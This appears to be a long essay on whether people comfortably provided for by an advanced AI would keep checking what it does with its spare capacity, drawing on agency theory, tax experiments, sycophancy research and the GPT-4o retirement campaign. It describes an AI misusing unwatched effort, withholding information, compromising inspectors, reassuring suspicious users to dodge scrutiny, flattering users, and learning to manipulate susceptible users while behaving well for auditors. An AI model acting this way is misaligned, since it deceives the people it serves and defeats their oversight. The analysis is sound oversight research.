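People who could switch the AI off would be in a much better position, because the AI would then stand to lose the use of all the rest of its effort. If that remainder were worth a thousand times what the AI could gain from some misuse, a chance of discovery slightly above one in a thousand would be enough to deter it, and a few reliable checks at random times might provide that chance. The remainder would then serve as the bond, and it would be a much better one than the AI's reputation for meeting people's needs well, because it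 becomes more valuable as the AI grows.

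## Whether people who are provided for watch the provider less

Random checks deter an AI only if somebody keeps making them, and people who live well may see little reason to bother. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out how much checking is worthwhile for a principal. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over some company matters but often little real authority, because the people below them know far more.

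Suppose the owner of a company (the principal) employs a manager (the agent) to find a new project. The owner's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The manager's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. The manager finds out what all the projects are worth with probability *e*. The owner can investigate too, and chooses her own probability *E* of finding out, at a cost that rises with *E*. If she finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the manager knows, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is

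*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of *E*,

which is highest when

(1 − *αe*)*B* = the marginal cost of *E*.

The left side is what she gains from investigating a little more. If *B* is 1 and investigating costs *E*²/2, the marginal cost is *E*. An owner with a mediocre manager who half shares her interests (*e* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5) should choose *E* = 0.70. With an excellent manager who almost fully shares her interests (*e* = 0.98 and *α* = 0.95), she should choose about 0.07.

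People who rarely check on a capable and well-meaning agent are therefore behaving sensibly, and a decline in checking need not be the loss of public spirit that Mill and Tocqueville feared. But people could easily get *α* wrong for an AI. They would estimate it from the work they can see, such as the dinners and the medicine, and might settle on 0.95. Suppose it is actually 0.3 for the remainder. They ought to choose an *E* of about 0.71, but they choose 0.07. They expect a payoff of 0.93 and get 0.34. With the right amount of checking they would have got 0.54, even after subtracting the effort it takes. Since their daily lives don't depend on the remainder, they aren't disappointed and so have no reason to revise the estimate.

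The same low level of checking could have other causes. People who knew that *α* was 0.3 would still choose 0.07 if they cared only a tenth as much about the remainder, or if investigating it took ten times as much effort. An observer who saw only that people seldom checked could not tell whether they trusted the AI, didn't care or found checking too difficult. Better telescopes would help only in the last case.

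### Eight billion principals

The owner in this example keeps the whole benefit of what she learns. Aghion and Tirole also consider *n* owners who share the benefit equally and are all informed as soon as one of them is. Each owner then gains only 1/*n* of a discovery's value and hopes that another will make it. With the cost function used above, if there are a very large number of owners and each has reason to be suspicious (*α* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.6), the chance that any of them finds out is only about 36%, compared with 70% for a single owner.

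Even 36% is optimistic for the remainder, because this formula treats the first few minutes of investigation as almost effortless. Anyone who wanted to learn about machinery on Mercury would need a good telescope before they could learn anything, and most people would reasonably leave that to others. Professional inspectors avoid this problem because looking is their job, but the public still has to care enough to pay them and read what they write.

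An agent can also make investigation easier by sharing what it already knows. Let *β* be the fraction of the manager's benefit that he still gets when the owner gets her way. In the model, a manager whom the owner can overrule gains from informing her only if *β* is greater than *e*. A very capable agent has the most to lose from informing the principal, because it nearly always gets its way when the principal is uninformed. If an AI's *e* is 0.98, it would not gain from informing people even if *β* were 0.95. This assumes that the AI acts on its own interests and puts no value on honesty, which its developers would try hard to prevent.

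In the model, the owner can reasonably approve a proposal blindly because the manager's favourite project never harms her. Aghion and Tirole add an example in which one of the projects would harm her. An uninformed owner can then refuse to approve anything until the manager gives her verifiable evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one. People could do the same with an AI whose work they barely understood, as long as they could check the evidence and their refusal would stop the work.

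### States that need no taxes

Rulers with oil have some of the independence that an AI would have, because they can pay for a government without asking their people for much. Political scientists call income a windfall when it goes straight to the government in large amounts and doesn't come from taxing ordinary business, as with oil revenue and foreign aid. According to a well-known theory, people who pay little tax don't feel that the government is spending their money, so they don't demand a say in how it is spent. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, contrasts this with a second explanation, in which people would gladly restrain their rulers but don't know enough to do so, which lets a government with a windfall steal more and still please them.

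The political scientist Michael Ross provided influential evidence for the theory in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. He thought part of the reason was low taxes and generous spending on patronage and the security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so they compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, and that oil did hold back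 democracy after that. If they are right, oil protects rulers only when they control the money, which fits the theory quite well. But the relevant evidence then covers only a few decades, in which oil states differed from others in many ways.

Kuwaitis kept watching a government that provided for them, but it could still shut down the parliament they used to do so. It therefore helps to consider people's wish to watch a provider separately from their power to act. Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. For decades they nevertheless elected a parliament known for questioning ministers aggressively and forcing some to resign. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

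An oil state is also less independent of its people than an AI that meets their needs with a millionth of its effort. Its rulers need soldiers to obey them and engineers to run the wells, and a crowd can storm the palace. If scrutiny of oil states is weak, scrutiny of an AI that needs nobody could be weaker still. But many oil states look after their people badly, so their history is a poor test of how closely contented people watch their provider.

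### Taxing people to see whether they watch

Researchers turned to experiments because comparisons of countries can't show what taxpayers are thinking. For *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Paler ran one with 1,863 adults in Blora, an oil-rich but poor district of Indonesia, shortly before a local election. One group was paid 10,000 rupiah for taking part, about half a day's farm wage, and learned that most of the district's money came from oil and the central government. The other group was paid 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax, which left them with the same amount, and learned that taxes made up a large part of the budget.

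Of the people who had paid the tax, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% of the others. The two groups were equally likely to return a postcard giving their opinion of the government. About 78% of people did so, which for most meant a walk of about ten minutes.

Half of each group also learned how the district spent its money. They had guessed that about 55% went on services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was about 30%. Learning about the spending raised the share who wanted to know more by 7 points in the untaxed group and 8 in the taxed group. Among untaxed people who were told about the spending, 79% wanted to learn more, about the same as the 77% of taxed people who were not told. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a second team using Paler's data and code reproduced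 seven of the eight claims it checked.

In this experiment, ignorance did at least as much to reduce scrutiny as not paying. That is encouraging for people in an AI's care, since they could get information without paying anything. But the people in Blora could easily judge what they learned, because a district that spends less than a third of its budget on services is plainly doing badly. Most readers would have no opinion about a report that an AI had spent 30% of its effort on some branch of mathematics.

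Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a real tax in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began collecting property tax door to door in randomly selected neighbourhoods. Collectors wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked most owners for about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

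Weigel then recorded who came to public meetings with officials or dropped off a written evaluation of the government at a box in the city centre. Doing either cost about a day's household income in fares and lost time. Across the 356 neighbourhoods in the analysis, participation was about 5 percentage points higher where the collectors had been, an increase of 31%. The effect did not appear to fade over the roughly eight months between the tax visit and the measurement. But ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, points out that many residents were being asked for the tax for the first time, so the study can't show whether the effect would last once they were used to it.

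Residents who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who had not, but residents registered as taxpayers were more likely to take part than those who were not registered. Weigel concludes that the results best fit a bargaining explanation, in which a government that asks for money gives people something to withhold. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood and the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?"

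This is bad news for oversight of an AI that asks for nothing, because people in Kananga began to make demands when the government wanted something from them, even before most of them had given it anything. Their wish to monitor the government depended partly on having some power, as Mill would have expected. Weigel also found some evidence, though weaker, for another explanation, that the collectors' visits made people see the government as more capable and more responsible for public services. An AI could have that effect without needing money, for instance by visiting every household to explain what it was doing.

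### When the source of the money made no difference

A larger experiment in Ghana and Uganda found no difference between taxes and windfalls in people's willingness to monitor the government. *On Revenues and Accountability* (De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) describes how interviewers told 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans that a large sum was about to reach their country, naming taxes, oil or foreign aid at random as the source. The interviewers then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, and donate some of their interview payment to groups that monitor the government.

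Just over half of participants in each country signed the petition in their own name. In Ghana, 48% gave money, compared with 57.5% in Uganda. On average, people gave away more than a third of what they had received. The source of the money made no meaningful difference to any of these results. About 30% of people could not recall the source later in the interview, but the source also made no difference among those who could. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference between the three sources when the money went to the government. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), suggests that value-added taxes hide what people pay and that people feel they own all public money, wherever it comes from.

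Both explanations have some support. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that the taxes associated with more accountable government are those people pay directly, and that hidden taxes did little to make Ugandans feel the budget was theirs. This may also explain the result in Blora, where people handed over cash, while the Ghanaians and Ugandans only heard a sentence about taxes. In further experiments in Ghana and Uganda, *Owning It* found that people who felt more strongly that public money was theirs demanded more accountability.

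People whom an AI provides for could still feel that they own its capacity. If they grew up believing that all of it belonged to them, they might watch the part not used to meet their needs as Ghanaians watch their oil money, even though they had paid nothing towards it. They would probably watch that part less if they thought of it as the AI's own business. The law could influence which view they took.

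These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people who pay nothing stop caring what a government does. They are much weaker evidence about people whose needs are already met. A Ugandan who gives up part of her interview fee to monitor oil money may do so because the money could build a clinic. People would not have that reason to monitor an AI that meets their needs with a tiny share of its effort, because it could waste half of the rest without depriving anyone of a clinic.

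### Giving people money with no conditions

Guaranteed-income experiments come closer to testing the effects of comfort. The non-profit OpenResearch ran one of the largest in the United States from late 2020 to 2023. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Both groups could spend the money however they liked. David Broockman, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments had little or no effect on recipients' political views or on how much they took part in politics.

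Recipients' participation in public life changed little, though Tocqueville would have expected them to withdraw and a more hopeful person might have expected them to use their new freedom to take part. Another paper from the same project found that recipients worked a little over an hour less a week than the comparison group, and that leisure accounted for most of the extra time. This counts against the hope that people with free time will use it to ask what an AI is doing, but the evidence is weak because they gained only about an hour a week.

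The experiment is informative because the money was assigned at random, and three years is long for a study of this kind. But recipients of $1,000 a month still had rent to pay and jobs to keep, and they knew the payments would end. OpenResearch had no power over them beyond the payments, so they had little reason to investigate it, and the political results concern their relationship with public life in general. If a lifetime of comfort does make people passive, the effect might appear only in a generation that had never known anything else. Unlike the monthly payments, an AI would also talk with the people it provided for, which might change how critically they judged it.

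### Rulers who live on their reputation

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman offer a more direct study of rulers who depend on satisfied people. In papers from 2015 onwards and in their book *Spin Dictators* (2022), they argue that many recent autocrats stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent, whereas earlier autocrats relied more on terror. Their leading example is Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. He held elections and ruined opponents with lawsuits, and Singapore became rich under him.

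In one model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and ordinary people cannot see which. They judge by their own living standards, official propaganda, and what a small, better-informed part of society tells them. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him. An incompetent ruler can survive by buying or censoring the informed minority and paying for propaganda, but this spending comes out of the economy and leaves the public slightly poorer, which is evidence against him. A severe enough economic shock brings him down because he can no longer afford to hide his incompetence from people who are worse off.

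People in this model always watch their living standards closely, and a ruler with something to hide fears that scrutiny. This suggests that good service could mislead people even if they stay alert, because they would be watching the wrong thing. Living standards are reasonable evidence of whether a ruler can run an economy, but they reveal little about what an AI wants to do with the rest of its effort.

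Economic shocks would also protect people much less than they do in the model. If a dictator spends a tenth of national income on maintaining his image, living standards fall by about a tenth. An AI could devote a thousand times as much capacity to persuasion as to people's needs and still have 99.9% of its capacity left, without lowering anyone's living standards. It could also use that spare capacity to make up for almost any bad harvest.

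The public would then learn about the remainder mainly from the informed minority. For an AI, that minority would be the inspectors and the few scientists who could follow some of its work. The AI could make a few hundred people very comfortable, or keep them busy with harmless questions. A drop in how often the inspectors reported problems might give the public some warning. If they had found fault several times a year and then found none for ten years, either the AI had improved or someone had compromised the inspectors. People would then have good reason to replace them and see whether the new inspectors agreed.

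An autocrat in this model cares about his reputation only because people can overthrow him, so the model doesn't apply to an AI that people can no longer remove, however closely they watch it.

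## Whether AI that pleases its users makes them less critical

Oil money reaches people as salaries or cheap petrol, but an AI that met people's needs would also talk with them, every day if they liked, about their marriages, worries and plans. Most people are less critical of their friends. If they treat a friendly AI the same way, they could become less able to judge it and less inclined to look at what it does, however much information they had. Researchers can study part of this now because hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI systems.

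### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's habit of agreeing with its users or flattering them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers there had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved 47% of the time. Across all the tests, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

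The flattery can be hard to spot because it often sounds neutral. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering AI or a critical one. After eight rounds of chat, those with the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the critical AI, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of the critical AI group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattering AI group.

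People also preferred the flattering AI. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, although it had only taken their side.

The researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. The first group trusted the reply less, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. According to Stanford, participants also rated the flattering and the critical AI as equally objective. AI could therefore still easily influence people who say they distrust it.

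These experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. The participants were all in the United States. The researchers measured the effect of a single reply or conversation, so the results don't show whether people get used to flattery and start to discount it.

### What happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read and rate the conversations. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures whether a conversation *could* have had such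 an effect. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered.

Conversations with severe potential to disempower the user were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirms a delusion or makes up facts, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Users mostly prompted this themselves by asking the AI whether they were wrong or what they should say, and they seldom argued with the answer.

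The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was still above average when the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-written message they immediately regretted. This makes sense because people can feel regret, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. Users' ratings may therefore give little warning of false beliefs, the harm that matters most for oversight.

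People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the study could not show how the same users would have rated a less flattering answer. It found that disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not establish why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters.

Users do not always want flattery. They rewarded it in individual answers from GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, but rejected it once they saw the pattern. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training in a new way, and that early testers had seemed to like the update. After the release, users posted screenshots of the model praising terrible ideas, and many complained.

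The April episode is also a small example of oversight that worked. Users noticed the change and objected, and OpenAI could undo it and had a commercial reason to listen.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Four months later, some users objected just as loudly when OpenAI took GPT-4o away. Two linked studies from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support help explain their campaign.

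Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names or requests for comfort. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most showed any given sign rarely or never. A small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

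*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more emotionally. People who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the longer conversations. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what four weeks without one would have done. Average dependence was low, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

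Strong attachment therefore seems to affect a small minority, but they can still put pressure on a company. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that a student told Sam Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

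Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% said that people relied on it for their work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the most vocal users and can't show how common the feeling was. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which looked at just 150 posts, found attachment in 38% of the English ones and 78% of the Japanese ones.

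In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, and many people with free accounts could not have chosen the model. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but this time OpenAI went ahead. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions of the model before it disappeared.

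The campaign had kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI said the feedback had also directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users had opposed a change that OpenAI presented partly as a safety improvement. Wu notes that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the advantages of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. The OpenAI employee known as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model".

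*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study that compares how safely different GPT models respond to distressed users, mentions a researcher's warning that people can become attached to a model tuned to their emotions and resist its retirement. GPT-4o did not need to plan this resistance, because training a model to please people may be enough to make them defend it. If a society decided to switch off an AI that had comforted everyone for thirty years, many more people might defend it, and they might not be able to bring themselves to switch it off even though they still could.

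However, the campaigners were far from passive. Lai found that the loss of choice did much to turn private grief into a public protest about users' rights. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, many arguing about how OpenAI should manage changes to its models. Some complaints had nothing to do with affection, such as those from people who had built a business around the model and lost access to it without notice. The campaigners watched OpenAI more closely than most of its customers did. Attachment made them protective of the AI and suspicious of the company behind it, but an AI that ran everything itself would have no such company.

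### When people stop checking

People can also become less critical of an AI that never flatters them, because it works well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it contained an error that an automatic check pointed out, and in the rest it contained an error that the check missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only the basics.

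Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. When they failed, they rated their confidence that they had succeeded at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

Few of them failed through laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond what the task required. In 40 cases they examined something the task's requirements gave them reason to worry about, in 35 they produced evidence that would have exposed the error, and in 30 they understood what the evidence meant. In one case, a program that was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

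Knowledge of the subject helped. Participants who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Most people who failed either did not know where to look or did not understand what they saw. Both problems would be worse for the remainder, because people there have no list of requirements to check against and no bill that should come to zero.

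Visible errors do seem to make people more attentive. In interviews with 12 other people, one said that an AI's reference to an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result came from only six people, and over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible error than before one, so the effect may be small or brief. If attention fades that quickly, an AI that almost never visibly failed would leave people inattentive nearly all the time.

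Less checking is often sensible. The people interviewed said they checked less when little was at stake, they were short of time, or the AI had done well before. In the model of an owner who monitors her manager, the owner should also check less in roughly the same cases. Checking every line would also remove most of the benefit of having an agent. In the experiment, people went wrong because they could not tell when a quick look was not enough.

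Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants the true results of their first three tasks. The share of hidden errors participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can become better overseers fairly quickly if someone who knows what they missed tells them.

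### Losing the skill to judge

Experts can lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues measured this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in a Lancet journal in 2025. Four Polish clinics had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

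These experienced doctors seem to have lost about a fifth of their success rate within months. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in the patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Patients may still have gained overall, because trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths with AI than without it. By the standard of *Who's in Charge?*, the doctors may have lost no more than the sailor with satellite navigation. But a sailor who can no longer read the stars can't tell when the navigation system is wrong, and a doctor who needs AI to find a growth would struggle to notice one that the AI missed.

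*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is a general problem and that overseeing AI wears down the overseer. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures. AI agents add what the paper calls approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user starts approving requests without reading them. The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Companies train models on people's reactions, so if tired overseers approve poor work, later models may learn to produce it.

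*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and adds no new measurements. It is most useful for thinking about the inspectors who might watch the rest of the AI's effort on everyone else's behalf. Inspectors would probably do most of their work with AI tools, so they would be more exposed than the public to the effects the paper describes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, building deliberate pauses into the software, and making sure they keep practising their own trade. For inspectors, that could mean regularly examining part of the AI's work without any AI help, even if this was slow and they found nothing.

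### From the service to the remainder

The evidence so far shows that people can become less critical of the service itself. None of these studies tested whether people who enjoy an assistant care less about what its maker does with the rest of its computers, so any effect on how well people oversee that other use is an inference.

Cheng and colleagues' experimental finding on integrity gives the inference some support. Integrity is a matter of character, which people expect to be the same everywhere. Someone who thinks an AI is honest because it took their side in a quarrel might therefore also believe its account of what it is doing on Mercury. Trust in an AI's competence need not spread this way, since people can trust a dentist's work without trusting the dentist's investments. After one conversation, trust in the AI's integrity was modestly higher, by 6 to 9%, and nobody has measured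 the effect after ten years.

Flattery might not make people less curious, though. A sycophantic AI agrees with whatever its user already thinks, including any suspicions. Suppose two neighbours ask such an AI about the machinery on Mercury. One assumes that all is well, and the AI agrees. The other suspects a plot, and the AI praises him for seeing through it. Both become more certain without learning anything, and the suspicious one may watch Mercury more closely. Claude has done something similar in some of the worst conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, where it told users they were right to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them. This kind of flattery damages people's judgement more than their curiosity. It could also produce so many false alarms that people stop listening to real ones, as they do in Christiano's story about the factories.

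An AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny would also reassure the suspicious neighbour, patiently and in terms that appealed to him. Studies of sycophancy provide little evidence about how well this would work, because today's models flatter people to please them, not to hide anything.

To test this inference, researchers could give several thousand people either a flattering assistant or a plain-spoken one for six months, then offer everyone a report on how the company divides its computing. They could count how many people in each group opened it, much as Paler counted the people in Blora who wanted to know more about their district's budget. They could also plant a misleading claim in the report, correct it afterwards, and compare how many people in each group had noticed it.

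## Whether consumer choice can steer an economy that mostly serves others

People may influence an AI company by what they buy, even if they never read a report on how it divides its computing. Customers who dislike a bakery's bread can go to another bakery without inspecting the ovens, and if enough of them leave, the first bakery improves its bread or closes. They only need to judge the bread and be able to leave. If markets controlled an AI's work in the same way, people might not need inspectors, as long as the AI had to sell them something.

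Economists call this idea consumer sovereignty, a term popularised in 1936 by the English-born economist William Hutt. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the term can describe how production ultimately serves consumers' wants and free markets respond to them, or it can express the ideal that people should judge any economy by how well it fulfils those wants. Hutt meant the ideal. By his definition, consumers are sovereign if they keep the power to buy or refuse, instead of letting a government use that power to command them. An economy that gave people what they wanted but no power to refuse it would not have met his standard. *Retrospectives* (Persky, 1993) finds that Hutt paid little attention to making consumers better off and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society.

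Hutt compared buying to voting. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, traces this comparison to the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that every penny spent in a market carries a vote. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises added that consumers can withdraw their mandate from a producer immediately, which voters usually can't do to a government. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, object that the richest buyers have millions of votes for each vote the poorest have. Hutt had seen this problem and proposed public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to make buyers more equal.

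Shoppers can also choose freely without steering the economy. The encyclopedia entry describes an authority that sets its own goals for the economy, produces whatever serves those goals, and lets people buy the output at prices set so that everything sells. It also describes an authority that learns people's wants from questionnaires and meets them without any market. An AI that asked people what they would like to eat and cooked it for free would do much the same. But people who pay nothing can't take their money elsewhere, so it would be up to the AI whether to keep asking.

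### Who decides what people want

If producers can choose what people want, buyers can steer the economy only where producers have already decided to go. *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958), argues that as a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. A neighbour's new car makes people want one too, and advertisers create wants deliberately. People's desire for more goods is then a poor reason to make more. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons torment every morning with a craving for silk shirts or orange squash. It would be kind to find him a shirt, but if he had bred the demons himself, he might be better off with fewer of them. Galbraith also noted that nobody has to tell a hungry man to want food. Advertising works on people who are comfortable enough to be unsure what they want, and an AI that met every satiable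 need would put everyone in that position.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that this conclusion did not follow. Hayek agreed that people learn nearly all their wants, apart from food, shelter and sex, from the society around them. But he argued that a love of Jane Austen is still important, even though nobody would want to read novels if none had ever been written. Every producer tries to shape what people want through advertising, but so do its rivals, and people also learn from one another. Hayek thought even someone under pressure from only one producer would soon be influenced more by other consumers' example. He conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, but he thought none could.

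Hayek was right that a want can come from other people and still be one's own. That leaves the factual question of how much control a single producer can have over people's wants. Hayek relied on rival producers and the example of other consumers to limit that control. If everyone talked every day with the same AI, it would have no rivals, and it would also influence the consumers whose example was supposed to check it. Frederic Benham, an economist who had studied with Hutt, wrote in 1938 that a monarch is still a monarch even if his slaves advise and cajole him. But that depends on how much they can sway his decisions.

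Companies train AI systems partly on users' reactions, so a system can earn approval in two ways. It can provide something closer to what users want, which is ordinary service, or it can change their wants to fit what it already provides, which is what worried Galbraith. Good ratings don't show which of the two has happened.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users when doing so earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the others. An auditor who tested such a model as an ordinary user would probably notice nothing. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so the experiments show that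 this training can produce manipulation, but not how common it is.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o supports both Galbraith and Hayek. Nobody wanted that model before OpenAI made it, and some users became attached to it partly because the company had trained it to please them, as Galbraith would have expected. But those users then refused the model that OpenAI wanted them to use instead. So for now AI companies look more like Hayek's producers, who influence what people want without determining it. A more capable AI that had talked with people since they were children might have much more control over what they want.

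According to *The Cultural and Aesthetic Roots of the Joyless Economy* (Di Giovinazzo, 2022), the economist Tibor Scitovsky thought mass production made it more profitable to please a large, undemanding majority than a minority with unusual tastes. In 1962 he called the growing neglect of minorities illiberal, because the chief merit of a market is that it can cater to different people separately. AI could correct much of this neglect, since it can write a novel for a single reader. But the wish to know what an AI does with the rest of its effort may also be a minority taste, and satisfying it takes telescopes and inspectors, which cost the same however many people want the answer. A market would tend to neglect that wish for the reason Scitovsky gave.

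### A shrinking share of output

Suppose that people consume 100 units a year and never want more, and that the economy's output starts at 100 and grows by 30% a year. After *t* years, people consume a share of

1/1.3ᵗ.

People's consumption would be about 7% of output after ten years, 0.5% after twenty and a millionth after about fifty-three. If buyers moved a tenth of their spending to another supplier, they would redirect 10% of the economy at the start but only 0.05% after twenty years. By then, annual output would be growing by about 100 units every week, which equals people's entire annual consumption. Even if people consumed 3% more each year, their share after twenty years would still be under 1%.

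Consumers account for a much larger share of the economy today. Their spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, as Kulveit and colleagues note, while household consumption in China is closer to 40%. Consumers also influence much of the rest of the economy. A bakery buys an oven because it expects to sell bread, so people who buy bread also steer the oven maker and the steelworks that supplies it. A low share therefore doesn't prove that consumers have lost control. Chinese factories, for instance, also supply consumers abroad. Consumers lose this indirect influence when a chain of suppliers no longer ends in anything that people buy. In the example, people never consume more than 100 units, so hardly any of the new equipment can be for making things they will buy.

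Fellner and Spash point to arms production in the United States as a large industry that shoppers don't steer. Voters can still cut its budget through Congress, so people can sometimes use their votes to control an industry that they can't control through what they buy.

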